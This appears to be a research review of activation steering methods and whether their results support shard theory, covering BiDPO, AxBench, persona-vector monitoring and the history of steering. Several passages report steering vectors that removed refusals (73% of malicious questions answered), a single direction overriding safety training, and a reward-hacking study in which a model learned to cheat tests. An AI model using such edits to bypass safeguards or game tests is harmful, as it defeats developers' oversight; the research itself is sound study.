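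The results on Llama 2 7B Chat were much stronger than CAA's. The model answered none of a set of malicious questions when it was unsteered or steered with CAA's vector, but it answered 73% with the trained vector added. Another attack appends a string of text optimized to defeat the model's training. It succeeded in 16% of cases, and subtracting the trained vector reduced this to zero. The four persona vectors that Cao and colleagues tested on MMLU changed the score by at most half a percentage point.

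BiDPO uses gradient descent, as Subramani and colleagues had, instead of steering without optimization. It doesn't draw on shard theory, since its new component comes from research on finetuning.

### The Gemini project

Shard theory guided Turner's next project. He had joined Google DeepMind, where he and Mark Kurzeja tried to make its Gemini models more truthful. He later explained that he thought a model's behaviour depended on the abilities and "conversational modes" it had learned, which he identified with shards, and on which of them the current situation activated. He thought it clear that the truthful mode was not always strongly active, so a vector could activate it more.

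The team also hoped steering would improve on prompting and finetuning, need fewer examples, and be quick enough to fix a newly discovered jailbreak. CAA had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested it did not carry over to Gemini 1.5, so they used BiDPO. They trained the vectors on 256 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and checked them on another 256. They usually scaled the vector to about 5% of the typical length of the residual stream.

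They compared it with multi-shot prompting, which puts all 256 training questions and their answers in the prompt, and with LoRA, a form of finetuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small addition to the weights.

| Method | Accuracy, first Gemini 1.5 Flash | Accuracy after the update to Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| Multi-shot prompting | 78.8% | 95% |
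| BiDPO vector | About 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | About 92% | At least 95% |
| BiDPO and LoRA together | 93.3% | No gain from combining them |

The other results on the first models were also good. Training for one step on one question raised accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Vectors that preserved most of the model's other abilities still raised accuracy by about 11 points. When another Gemini model compared free-form answers, it chose the steered model's 56.6% of the time, and a team inside the company strongly preferred steered models to ones with a system prompt. One early warning was that the vectors lowered MMLU scores when the model reasoned in writing before answering.

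After DeepMind updated Gemini 1.5, almost every result reversed. Prompting and LoRA now beat the vector, and training on one question no longer helped. The steered model's free-form answers became slightly worse than the unsteered model's, and the internal team strongly preferred the system prompt.

The vector trained on all 256 questions had not become weaker, and in the table it still raised accuracy by 17.6 points. Prompting caught up with the vector because the updated models were much better at learning from instructions and examples. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version of the models had been unusually poor at this, and that they might have saved a lot of time if they had noticed.

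Some of the early success also came from an error. On HaluEval, which tests whether a model recognises made-up answers, the vector seemed to raise accuracy from 25% to 56%, but someone had reversed the labels of the correct answers. The team came to distrust TruthfulQA too, because its multiple-choice questions are of low quality and the vector may only have made the model rely on simple patterns in them. If so, even the gain of 17.6 points is weak evidence that the vector made the model more truthful.

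The team called the outcome largely negative. In January 2025, Turner added it to a public list of his mistakes and described it as "slight negative evidence against both shard theory" and his understanding of how models work. He wrote that he had lost a bet, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had been more right about this line of research.

The word "slight" seems fair, because Turner's expectation depended both on shards and on the separate assumption that an ordinary prompt leaves the truthful mode partly inactive. A prompt also changes the model's activations, so if a good prompt already activates that mode fully, adding a vector can't activate it further.

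### Benchmarks against prompting and finetuning

The Gemini project concerned one property and one family of models. In the same month, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared a dozen methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in Google's open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each method had up to 144 training examples per concept. The steered model then had to answer ordinary instructions while working the concept in. GPT-4o-mini gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for expressing the concept (C), for relevance to the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

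score = 3/(1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer that gets 2, 1 and 2 points has an overall score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that talks fluently about the Golden Gate Bridge no matter what it is asked therefore gets an overall score of zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects whether a text contains the concept. The last column shows the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it.

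| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.731 | 1.075 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (finetuning of activations) | 0.722 | 0.777 | Not tested |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 | Not tested |
| ReFT-r1 (trained vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.695 |

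The steering scores are for layer 20, and the detection scores are averages over both models. Difference in means, the method closest to CAA, detected concepts as well as any other method but was poor at getting the model to produce them. Prompting improved more than the other methods with a larger model, much as it had improved with the Gemini update.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to difference in means. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write the examples with the concept, while the Gemma model wrote those without it, in reply to different instructions, so the vector also contains the difference between the two models' writing styles. CAA's pairs, by contrast, differ only in one letter. The comparison may also underrate sparse autoencoders, which are used to look for concepts in a model's activations without labelled examples. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected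 and labelled the autoencoder's features more carefully and nearly matched LoRA.

A steering method has since beaten prompting on this benchmark. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) introduces vectors trained to mimic a prompt's effect on the activations, with a strength that varies from word to word. A-PSR, the version that acts on every layer, outscored prompting at layer 20 of both models. It scored higher because its answers expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model they were noticeably less relevant to the instruction.

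The benchmark measures only some of the damage that steering can do. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 23 methods on the same two models and added tests of knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. They averaged eleven kinds of side effect, each scaled to the range of its measure. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage on this average. On the larger model, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2, and its side effects averaged 12% of each measure's range.

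They also tested whether vectors built from English examples work on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. These are some of their results for the smaller model. The first three columns are changes in English on the 0-to-2 scales, and the last is the share of the improvement in the overall score that remains in the other languages.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Share kept in other languages |
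|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.67 | 0.15 | 43% |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

For every training pair, Yang and colleagues had one model write both responses to the same instruction, which avoids most of the unfairness in AxBench. Difference in means still did badly, so poor data can't explain all of its weakness. The method does need few examples, and it kept a relatively large part of its modest effect when the researchers gave it only a handful.

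Despite this result, other methods may still be better than prompting for some purposes. A prompt has no coefficient to raise, so someone who needs a concept expressed very strongly can get more of it from A-PSR if they accept the damage. The average also depends on giving eleven side effects equal weight. Both benchmarks use Gemma-2, a pair of small models from 2024. The Gemini project and the scores of the two Gemma models suggest that prompting gains more than steering as models improve, but neither benchmark tests this on a current frontier model.

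### More than one direction

If many concepts have no single direction, a more flexible edit might steer them better. FLAS, in the table above, uses a trained network to move the activations along a path whose direction depends on their current values, instead of adding one vector everywhere. In English, its gain in concept expression was 1.06, over three times the 0.31 for difference in means. In other languages, FLAS's gain fell to 0.47, while that of difference in means stayed the same. The added flexibility may have fitted FLAS closely to English text. A-PSR, which varies the strength of a fixed direction, lost no concept expression in other languages, so adjusting the strength may be the safer improvement.

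*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a small set of directions for each concept. This method beat every other activation method in all 12 combinations of model and test, and its AxBench scores were 75 to 151% higher than those of difference in means. Prompting still did better on AxBench, but the new method beat it on TruthfulQA and on tests of personality and emotion in all three models. Yang and colleagues did not include the method among the 23 they compared, so its wider side effects are less clear. If the result holds up, prompting is ahead mainly at making models mention topics, a task that a plain instruction can describe completely.

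### Persona vectors

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which also deal with personality. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, a developer describes a trait in ordinary language, and an automatic procedure produces some responses that show the trait and others that don't. The vector is the difference between the two groups' average activations, as in CAA. Subtracting it can suppress a trait that finetuning has introduced by accident. Later researchers made ten such vectors, one for each end of each of the five standard personality dimensions, and combined them by addition.

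The vector can also serve as a monitor. A developer records the activations h while the model runs normally and computes how far they point along the persona vector v:

m = (h · v)/|v|

A rise in m indicates that the trait is becoming stronger, and measuring m doesn't require adding anything to the model. The AxBench results suggest that a simple difference in means is better suited to this kind of monitoring than to steering, since it was excellent at detection but weak at control. Panickssery and colleagues had noticed something similar in Llama 2, where the activations at the words "I cannot help" pointed along the refusal vector.

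Persona vectors use the same arithmetic as ActAdd, including the subtraction, but the rationale for them is that personality traits have linear directions, which doesn't involve shards. After 2023, only the Gemini project's central idea clearly came from shard theory, because Turner was running the project.

### What became of the conjecture

The best later evidence for Turner's conjecture that simple additions can deeply change alignment-relevant properties comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024). They computed a refusal vector from an average difference in activations, then made chat models refuse far more often by adding it and far less often by removing it. Developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests, and a single direction was enough to override that training. Tristan Hume had suggested a similar experiment, in which a vector makes a model reveal a secret it has been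 reliably keeping.

There is little evidence that steering vectors change a model's values in the stronger sense of the goals it pursues. When researchers asked Llama 2 whether it would like to be president of the United States, adding BiDPO's power-seeking vector at twice the normal strength produced a definite yes, and subtracting the vector made the model decline. The vector changed how the model described itself. CAA's questions about survival and corrigibility measure the same kind of change, and AxBench scores only the text of single answers. None of these tests checks whether a steered model pursues a different goal over a long task.

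Even the refusal result has two possible explanations. The model may give less weight to avoiding harm, or it may no longer detect that the request is harmful, much as the mouse seems to have stopped detecting the cheese.

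## Whether the steering results support shard theory

When Turner's team published the maze results in March 2023, one reader found the work well informed but couldn't see what it had to do with shard theory. Turner replied that the theory claims that an agent has several goals, each active in certain situations, that past reinforcement shows which goal will be active where, and that each goal consists of small parts that an experimenter can adjust separately. His team had looked for shards, he wrote, "and (I think) found them". In another reply he called the work strong evidence for the theory.

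The results support shard theory only as far as it made them more probable than its rivals did. There are three rivals to consider:

- **Linear representation alone.** Networks encode many features as directions, so adding a vector changes whatever later layers compute from that direction. This account contains no theory of values.
- **One misgeneralized goal with noise.** Training gave the agent a single, simple, unintended goal, such as reaching the top-right corner. It strays from that goal at random, because it samples its moves and the network is imperfect.
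- **Edited perception.** The vectors change what the network registers about the maze, and leave alone how much the agent wants anything. This is a claim about the vectors, so it could be true of an agent with shards. But the vectors' success would then be poor evidence for the shards.

| Shard theory's claim | Linear representation alone | One goal with noise | Edited perception |
|---|---|---|---|
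| Several goals, each active in certain situations | No prediction | The maze doesn't affect which goal the mouse pursues | No prediction |
| Past reinforcement shows which goal is active where | No prediction | The same goal is active everywhere | No prediction |
| Goals have separately adjustable parts | Any network has separately adjustable features | The parts all serve one goal | The parts are detectors |

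### Several goals in one agent

The rival explanation, that the mouse has only one goal, fits these results poorly. Mini and colleagues reasoned that if the mouse chose between cheese and corner at random, nothing about the maze would predict its choice, but three distances predicted it fairly well. Noise also can't easily explain why a mouse whose only goal is the corner would reach the cheese in most of these mazes, where it had to leave the route to the corner to get there.

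A single goal could still explain the results if it were complicated enough. Pope made a general version of this point on AXRP. Researchers can rewrite a neural network as an optimizer with an explicit objective, called an energy function, and get identical outputs. But the objective is then no easier to understand than the weights. So the single-goal view is a real alternative to shard theory only if the goal has to be simple.

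The mouse's behavior in mazes without inner walls or cheese also fits badly with a simple corner goal. It headed for the upper right only when it was near an edge, and showed no clear direction in the middle. An agent that simply wanted to reach the corner would head there from anywhere. But these mazes are unusual, so the evidence is weak, and it counts nearly as much against a simple corner shard as against a corner goal.

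Turner also argued that the agent's behaviour counts against the view that training selects the policies that earn the most reward, with the network's other tendencies only breaking ties. Reaching the top-right region earned no reward by itself in training. If training had selected for reward first, he argued, it would have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese. A reader doubted that anyone held this view, since it would predict agents that memorise their training mazes.

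Another weakness of the argument is that training rewards the whole policy, not each goal within it. Even the view Turner was attacking allows for an agent that goes to the corner region first and then looks for cheese.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that the network has several goals rather than one simple goal. But most of this evidence comes from watching the mouse while the network was unedited, so it doesn't depend on steering vectors.

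### Goals that follow from past reinforcement

Turner has insisted that shard theory rules out some behavior. He uses it to explain why people in experiments obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat: earlier reinforcement in similar situations had strengthened their shards for deference. Under the theory, he wrote, it would be surprising if ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. This answers the charge that a shard can explain anything, but the same behavior would be just as surprising under nearly every account of learning, so the example gives no reason to prefer shard theory.

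The maze results have the same problem. Shard theory predicts the best-supported effect, the mouse's preference for cheese near the top-right corner, but so does the ordinary observation that networks perform best on inputs like their training data. The prediction more specific to the team's reasoning, about the distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region, failed.

Comparing agents with different training histories is a better test. If past reinforcement determines where cheese attracts the mouse, an agent that found cheese throughout a large region should be less affected by how close the cheese is to the corner. Mini and colleagues' regression coefficients for 13 agents allow a rough check. The coefficient for the cheese's distance from the corner averages -1.59 for the six agents with the smallest training regions (3×3 to 8×8 squares) and -1.74 for the six with the largest (10×10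 to 15×15), so the effect shows no sign of weakening.

This is weak evidence against the claim, because each regression used few mazes and the sizes of such coefficients are unreliable. Reinforcement does matter on a coarser scale, since the agents that always found cheese in or right next to the corner square during training never pursued it outside the top-right region. Shard theory gives no formula for how quickly a goal should weaken as situations become less like the rewarded ones.

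### Goals with separately adjustable parts

Turner's evidence for this claim was that editing channel 42 moved the mouse only in certain areas, unlike editing channel 55. Mini also used integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each activation contributes to an output, and found signs that the later layers use the two channels very differently. The team had some reason to be surprised that the channels were so easy to use. If the network had computed the corner's location from the cheese's location, for example, moving the cheese signal in one channel but not another could have ruined its navigation.

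Linear representation alone also predicts separately adjustable parts, so finding them is weaker evidence for shard theory. Earlier findings about networks that have no goals predict them too, and Pope gave several examples on AXRP. Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of a transformer usually does little harm. Residual networks, in which each layer adds to a running total, behave somewhat like collections of many shallower networks. A language model can also represent several versions of one concept at once. For example, a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another may rely on how many words the sentences share, even though it also has a better representation of implication.

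Pope took this as a sign that deep learning tends to produce broad collections of computations rather than a single objective. He may be right, but a model that compares sentences has no goals. If networks usually have overlapping, separately adjustable parts, finding eleven overlapping channels for cheese was likely whether or not the agent had shards.

An agent with only one goal could have such parts too. Suppose a mouse wants only cheese and stores the cheese's position in eleven places. Changing one of them might partially redirect the mouse, which is what the team saw. Channel 42 fits shard theory better, because a part that matters only in some areas is at least contextual. But the team admitted they didn't understand when the channel steers the mouse.

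### Did the cheese vector change a motivation?

The cheese vector should have been the clearest case of adjusting a goal, but it worked only when subtracted.

The following table uses invented probabilities to show how the two results bear on the question. It compares a vector that changes how strongly the agent wants cheese with one that changes whether the network registers cheese at a given location.

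| | Vector changes a motivation | Vector changes perception |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting it stops the mouse seeking the cheese | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| If so, adding it does nothing | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Both results | 0.12 | 0.42 |

Suppose the two explanations start out equally probable. The success of the subtraction doesn't change that, because both explanations made it equally likely. The failure of the addition is more likely if the vector changes perception (0.7) than if it changes a motivation (0.2), so the probability that it changes a motivation falls from 50% to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.42), or 22%.

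This is a conclusion about the vector, and shard theory doesn't specify what a contrast between two images will capture. If a shard theorist had thought both explanations equally likely, the theory would have given the two results a probability of

0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.42 = 0.27

An agent with a fixed objective has no motivation to turn up or down, so a vector can work only through its perception, and the results had a probability of 0.42. The odds on shard theory are then multiplied by 0.27/0.42, or 0.64. They fall less for a shard theorist who was more confident that the vector would work through perception, but with these numbers they can't rise. To keep them from falling, a shard theorist would have to argue that a motivation can easily be at its maximum already, so that 0.2 should be more like 0.7. That argument is hard to reconcile with the mouse's behavior, since it often misses the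 cheese.

A reader asked Turner why he described channel 55 as part of a motivation when it seemed only to encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that he would count a change in that belief as a change in the motivation. By "cheese-seeking motivation" he meant whatever part of the network's computation attracts the mouse to a target that moves with the cheese. He added that any motivation must consist of simpler operations that aren't motivations, and that this will feel odd the first few times we see it.

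Turner is right that a motivation must consist of something simpler. But on his definition, painting over the cheese in the picture would also change the mouse's motivation, at least while the paint is there. The reader's distinction between changing beliefs and changing values has practical consequences. He expected that changing a belief would not reliably produce a chosen kind of behaviour in an agent that makes complicated plans, whereas changing its values might. Turner agreed about beliefs, and said he was more interested in how learned motivations are structured than in controlling agents this way.

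The top-right vector is a better case for shard theory, because the corner contains no object for the vector to hide and the vector works when added. It may raise the priority of the corner, as Mini and colleagues suggest. But the network also perceives the corridor used to make the vector, and the vector seems to draw the mouse to a fixed place in the picture. The top-right and cheese vectors can work together, which shows that the two influences are partly separate, but two separate perceptions would combine in the same way.

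The best evidence for contextual motivation comes from cases where the network detects the cheese but the mouse ignores it, as happened in mazes without inner walls. There, the cheese's effect on the later layers was strongest when the mouse was next to it and considerably weaker by about four squares away diagonally, which is eight steps. Ordinary discounting can't explain such a steep decline, because if the agent discounted reward by 1% per step, cheese eight steps away would still be worth 92% of its full value. Something between detecting the cheese and acting on it depends on the situation, as shard theory predicts. But the experimenter measured this for cheese in only one corner and didn't use a steering vector.

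### What GPT-2-XL can test

GPT-2-XL never received a reward, so steering it to talk about weddings can't test shard theory's account of how reward forms values. David Udell, who worked on the GPT-2-XL experiments, describes the theory in a LessWrong overview as an explanation of how the learned values of reinforcement-learning agents depend on their reinforcement. The theory makes confident predictions about such agents and less confident ones about models trained the way GPT-2-XL was.

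The usual reply is that shard theory covers learned computations generally. In Pope's version, given on AXRP, people learn mostly by predicting what they will sense, with a little reinforcement learning to direct the result. He said the theory's role is to show that this combination is "the type of thing that you could get actual values out of". He also thought language models arguably have broader values than people, because with the right prompt they can act on almost anyone's.

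But GPT-2-XL had only the first half of Pope's combination. And if every update to a network's weights counts as a reinforcement event, shards are very common. Even a computation that closes an open bracket is a shard, because it is active only in certain contexts, influences what the model writes next, and exists because training strengthened it in similar contexts. On that reading, shard theory predicts that experimenters can steer GPT-2-XL, but only because it predicts little more than linear representation does. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to one, so the steering results hardly affect the case for shard theory. Turner and colleagues' abstract presents steering as a way to control a model's behaviour, alongside finetuning and prompting, and doesn't claim that the results support shard theory.

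Chat models are a fairer test, since developers train them on people's preferences after training them to predict text. The Gemini project tried to use shard theory on such a model, and Turner counted its disappointing outcome as slight evidence against the theory. If he was right, success would have been evidence for the theory, because a failure counts against a theory only if success was more likely under that theory than under its rivals.

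### Finding shards, or restating policy gradients

Another criticism is that shard theory only restates how reinforcement learning works. It came up in the discussion of *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, an experiment on a language model that solved programming problems. Some of the tests were wrong, and a program could pass those only by cheating. The researchers generated solutions with a prompt that encouraged cheating, discarded every solution that cheated, and trained the model on the 146 honest ones without the prompt. The model then cheated more. In 32% of the training examples, the written reasoning included an intention to pass the tests, even though the final program was honest.

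Turner called this a win for the idea that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, although the researchers trained the model to imitate chosen answers, without using a reward. A critic replied that people had discussed agents that earn high reward for the wrong reasons long before 2022. In his view, the good parts of shard theory are "basically just explaining policy gradient RL to the safety community", though he said the community needed the explanation and shard theorists deserve credit for it. Turner objected that earlier writers had kept describing trained agents as maximizing reward, which is a different and mistaken claim.

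A third participant noticed that Turner's idea could refer to written reasoning or to the computation inside the network. Training on a piece of written reasoning clearly makes that reasoning more likely. But training changes the network in whatever way most easily makes the output more likely, and this may not strengthen the computation that originally produced the output.

A small made-up example shows why this matters for the maze. Suppose a mouse goes right with probability

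P = 1/(1 + e^-(w1 x1 + w2 x2))

where x1 is 1 if the cheese is to the right, -1 if it is to the left and 0 if there is none, and x2 is 1 or -1 in the same way for the corner. At first w1 = 1 and w2 = 0, so the mouse follows the cheese and ignores the corner. In a training maze both lie to the right, so P is 0.73. The mouse goes right and receives a reward R. A policy-gradient algorithm with learning rate η then changes each weight by

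Δw = ηR(1 - P)x

With ηR = 1, both weights rise by 0.27. In a maze without cheese, the mouse chose at random before the reward, and now it goes towards the corner 57% of the time. The reward has created an attraction to the corner, although the corner did not influence the rewarded choice.

This partly confirms the criticism. A mixture of cheese-seeking and corner-seeking follows from the update rule alone, so finding one in a real agent gives little reason to believe anything further about shards. But the example also shows that shard theory does more than restate the update rule. "Reward strengthens the computations that led to it" at best approximates what a policy gradient does, and in the example it doesn't explain where the corner goal came from. The theory also claims that shards bid for plans and gain or lose power. These claims go well beyond the update rule, and no steering experiment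 has tested them.

The steering results partly match Pope and Turner's definition of a shard. The cheese-tracking channels influence decisions, and there is some evidence that the influence varies with the situation. But the definition also requires similar past reinforcement events to have produced the channels, and the team has almost no evidence of that because they studied a finished network and didn't follow how the channels developed. The channels could well be parts of a shard, but they could equally be the machinery for locating cheese that any cheese-seeking agent needs. Mini and colleagues conclude more cautiously in their paper that policy networks "may be well-understood as pursuing multiple context-dependent goals".

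### An experiment that could separate the theories

A better test would control what the agent learns to seek and where. Researchers could train a new maze agent to find cheese and coins, which earn the same reward. Cheese would appear only in mazes with blue walls, and coins only in mazes with red walls. They would then test the agent in mazes of both colours, with cheese and coins at equal distances. An agent with one simple goal, such as reaching the nearest rewarding object, should choose each about equally often, whatever the wall colour. Shard theory predicts that the trained agent will prefer cheese in blue mazes and coins in red ones. A second agent, trained with the colours swapped, should have the opposite preferences.

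The steering test would use grey mazes, where neither object has an advantage. The researchers would record the activations when the mouse turns towards the cheese and when it turns towards the coin, average each group over many positions, and subtract the coin average from the cheese average. If this vector changes a motivation, adding it should make the mouse choose cheese more often wherever the cheese is, and subtracting it should do the reverse. Simple classifiers should still detect both objects and the wall colour as accurately as before. If the vector works only when the output of one of these classifiers changes, it is changing what the mouse perceives. Linear representation alone would allow the vector to work, but it gives no reason to expect that, in normal mazes, one agent's activations will point further along the vector when the walls are blue and the other's when they are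 red.

To address the problem of GPT-2-XL, the researchers could train a second network to imitate the first agent's moves without any reward. If the second network had the same preferences and responded to steering in the same way, that would show that reward isn't necessary for either. It would also fit the broad version of shard theory, in which any training can form shards.

None of this would distinguish shard theory from a plain account of policy gradients, which also predicts that wall colour will matter. The critic who raised that objection thought the interesting open question was how far the outcome of reinforcement learning depends on the path that training takes. Researchers could give two agents the same mazes in a different order, blue first for one and red first for the other, and check whether their preferences still differ after both have learned to earn the full reward.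 Shard theorists have generally held that the path strongly affects which values form. Yet Pope, in a note added to the AXRP transcript, argued that deep learning isn't very sensitive to order, and cited a finding that different image classifiers learn their training images in much the same sequence. Researchers could learn something about reinforcement learning from the experiment, but they couldn't count the result for or against shard theory until its proponents agree on what they expect.

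## Whether steering vectors would have been found without shard theory

Shard theory may deserve credit for steering vectors even if the steering results do little to support it, since even a false theory can help produce a lasting result, as Carnot's theory of heat did. The evidence comes from Turner's statements about where the idea came from and from what other researchers did at about the same time without the theory.

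### Turner's accounts of the idea

The March 2023 maze write-up credits Turner with the idea for the cheese vector, so he is the right source on its origin. He has described it several times.

In the write-up, Turner explained that his team liked to run quick experiments, and he made light of literature reviews and "fancy theory". He named as his inspiration the "truth vector" work, a December 2022 paper in which Burns and colleagues used contrasting pairs to look for a direction that separates true from false. Turner wondered whether a difference in activations would similarly give a cheese vector, and whether subtracting it would make the mouse ignore the cheese. This subtraction was the first edit the team tried on the network.

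He replied below the write-up to the reader who couldn't see the connection with shard theory, saying that without the theory he would not have tried the project or its interventions, and that it had helped him throughout. But he had not yet carefully worked out how much credit it deserved, which he thought would require going back to the predictions and reasoning he had recorded beforehand.

In 2024 he called the cheese vector his first idea for how to interpret the network. In January 2025 he wrote more specifically, on his public list of mistakes, that he had tried it because he wanted to change how strongly the agent's cheese-seeking shard was activated. He also wrote there that he had "(re?)discovered" steering vectors in 2023.

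These accounts are compatible. The contrasting pair and the search for a direction came from Burns and colleagues, while shard theory gave a reason to study this agent and something to change in it. The remark about fancy theory seems to express a preference for running an experiment over spending a month justifying it.

However, the only account in which shard theory suggested this particular edit is the one Turner wrote in 2025, two years after the event. The account from March 2023, about two months after the event, mentions only the truth vector at that point in the story. The March write-up gives the later version some support, because the team reported there that their first hypothesis had been a general "cheese motivation" that they were adding or subtracting. Someone who set out to turn down a shard would start from that hypothesis. The 2025 account is also more credible because Turner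 gave it while explaining an error, not to claim credit.

The dates also fit a joint explanation. By January 2023, the main essay on shard theory was four months old and the paper by Burns and colleagues was about one month old. The paper therefore looks like the more immediate trigger, but the team had also only just begun to work on the maze network, so the timing may mean little.

Turner is the best source on what he was thinking, and his claim that he wouldn't have tried the project without shard theory is easy to believe, since the project was meant to look for shards. But he helped to create both the theory and the method, which gives him a reason to believe that the theory led to the method, and he can speak only for himself. The records he proposed to consult don't settle the matter. The one behavioural experiment he proposed before the project was about straight-line distance to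 the cheese, and he first wrote down probabilities about steering after the cheese vector had worked in a few mazes.

Shard theory very probably helped prompt the first experiment. There is less evidence that it gave Turner good reason to expect success. He had expected such edits to break the later layers, and he tried the subtraction largely because it took little effort.

### Inference-time intervention

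On 6 June 2023, a few weeks after the GPT-2-XL write-up, Kenneth Li and four co-workers published *Inference-Time Intervention*, which describes a method for making language models more truthful. Li had previously edited the activations of Othello-GPT.

The new method works on attention heads, the separate units within each attention layer that move information between tokens. *Inference-Time Intervention* uses TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions that Turner later used on Gemini, and has four steps:

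1. Run the model on questions followed by answers labelled true or false, and record the output of every head at the last token.
2. For each head, train a linear probe to tell true answers from false ones, and keep the 48 heads whose probes are most accurate.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average activations for false answers from the average for true answers. The result gives a direction θ, scaled to a length of 1.
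4. While the model writes, shift each chosen head's output x at every token:

x' = x + 15σθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along θ. If the averages for true and false answers were one standard deviation apart, this would be the ActAdd formula with a coefficient of 15.

Li's group started from the observation that a model can encode which answers are true and still write false ones. Probes on some attention heads could pick out true answers with about 83% accuracy, but the model's own answers were right only about 30% of the time. The intervention raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA finetuned to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%. The method did better than finetuning on the same few hundred examples, but no better than a prompt containing examples. One reader thought much of the gain came from style, because the steered model's answers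 were humbler and made fewer claims. He also guessed that the language model used as the judge had misclassified 10 to 20% of the answers.

The group also tried the probe's direction in step 3, but the difference of averages worked better. Their best version therefore finds directions by subtraction, as ActAdd does, though it needs trained probes to choose the heads and labelled answers to average over.

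Li explained inference-time intervention as a way of using Burns and colleagues' technique to intervene on a model. The cheese vector and inference-time intervention therefore both drew on the same December 2022 paper. Li's explanation is about models that encode the truth but write something else, and it doesn't involve shards.

There is some evidence that Li's group did not get the idea from Turner's. A June 2024 revision of *Inference-Time Intervention* cites the GPT-2-XL write-up and Subramani and colleagues, but not the maze results. A citation in a revision made a year later is poor evidence of what the group knew during the work. A reader of Li's announcement who knew both of Turner's write-ups called the averaging step an "independent development" of activation addition, and Turner has described Li's work as concurrent. Neither remark proves independence, but Turner was complaining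 about too little credit in the same period, so he would hardly have called the work concurrent if he had seen signs of borrowing.

### Representation engineering

Four months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) introduced a broader programme with a different justification in *Representation Engineering*. They drew on a debate in neuroscience about whether to explain thought through connections between individual neurons or through patterns of activity across large populations of them. They favoured the second view and proposed to study neural networks in the same way.

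To find a direction, they show a language model a text, ask it to consider how much of some concept the text contains, and record the activations at the last token before its answer. For a behaviour such as lying, they record activations under one prompt that calls for the behaviour and another that doesn't. They then compute the differences between pairs of recordings and use principal component analysis to find the direction along which those differences vary most.

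For behaviours, they first reverse the sign of every other difference. If each difference is s + e_i, where s is the part that all pairs share and e_i is noise, the shared part becomes s, -s, s, -s and so on. As long as the noise is small, this alternation is the largest source of variation, so the analysis returns a direction close to the average difference, though it may point the opposite way. In such cases the method is similar to CAA, which takes the average directly.

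Zou and colleagues use the direction both to read a model and to steer it. They can add it, subtract it, or remove whatever part of the activations R lies along it:

R' = R - [(R · v)/|v|²] v

They also steer with what they call a contrast vector, which they compute for every new input by running the model under two opposite prompts and taking the difference between the runs. This worked much better than a fixed vector but requires extra forward passes each time, so they also finetuned small additions to the weights to imitate its effect.

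Their best-known result was an improvement of 18.1 percentage points on TruthfulQA over the model's accuracy without examples. Accuracy also rose when they only read the truthfulness direction. Scoring each answer by how far the activations pointed along it raised the largest Llama 2 chat model from 29.9% to as much as 69.8%.

This work's reasoning doesn't depend on shard theory, but it isn't an independent discovery of steering. Zou and colleagues describe ActAdd as the culmination of a series of blog posts by Turner's group, which presumably includes the maze write-up, and they also cite Li's method. A reader posting as Dan H, almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, the paper's last author, had argued with Turner's team in the comments on the GPT-2-XL write-up in May 2023, so the group knew about activation additions well before they published. Their work does add evidence of a second route to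 the same kind of experiment, which a researcher could follow without any view about how reward forms values.

### Who was first depends on what counts as publication

| First public version | Work | Connection with shard theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Subramani and colleagues steer GPT-2 with optimized vectors | None |
| September 2022 | Pope and Turner's main essay | The theory itself |
| December 2022 | Burns and colleagues' truth direction | None |
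| March 2023 | Maze write-up, on experiments begun by January | Helped to prompt the project |
| May 2023 | GPT-2-XL write-up | Same group |
| 6 June 2023 | Inference-time intervention | None |
| 20 August 2023 | ActAdd preprint by Turner and colleagues | Same group |
| October 2023 | Representation engineering | None in its reasoning, but it cites ActAdd |

Turner's group steered a language model with activation differences at most five weeks before Li's group if forum posts count, but Li's group was first by 75 days if only preprints count. In the argument below the GPT-2-XL write-up, Dan H defended using the date when a full-length paper first appears as a preprint. He said this is the usual standard, because otherwise researchers would race to publish fragments before doing careful work.

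That rule is reasonable for awarding priority, but not for deciding who influenced whom. The earliest public description matters there, whatever its format, because readers could learn the method from the forum post in May, and some were running it on other models within days or weeks.

### Would someone have steered language models with activation differences?

Steering vectors would almost certainly have been found without shard theory, because people had already found them. In 2021, Antverg and Belinkov added differences between average activations inside a language model, though that model only fills in missing words. Li's group started from probes and found steering vectors for models that write freely within weeks of Turner's group.

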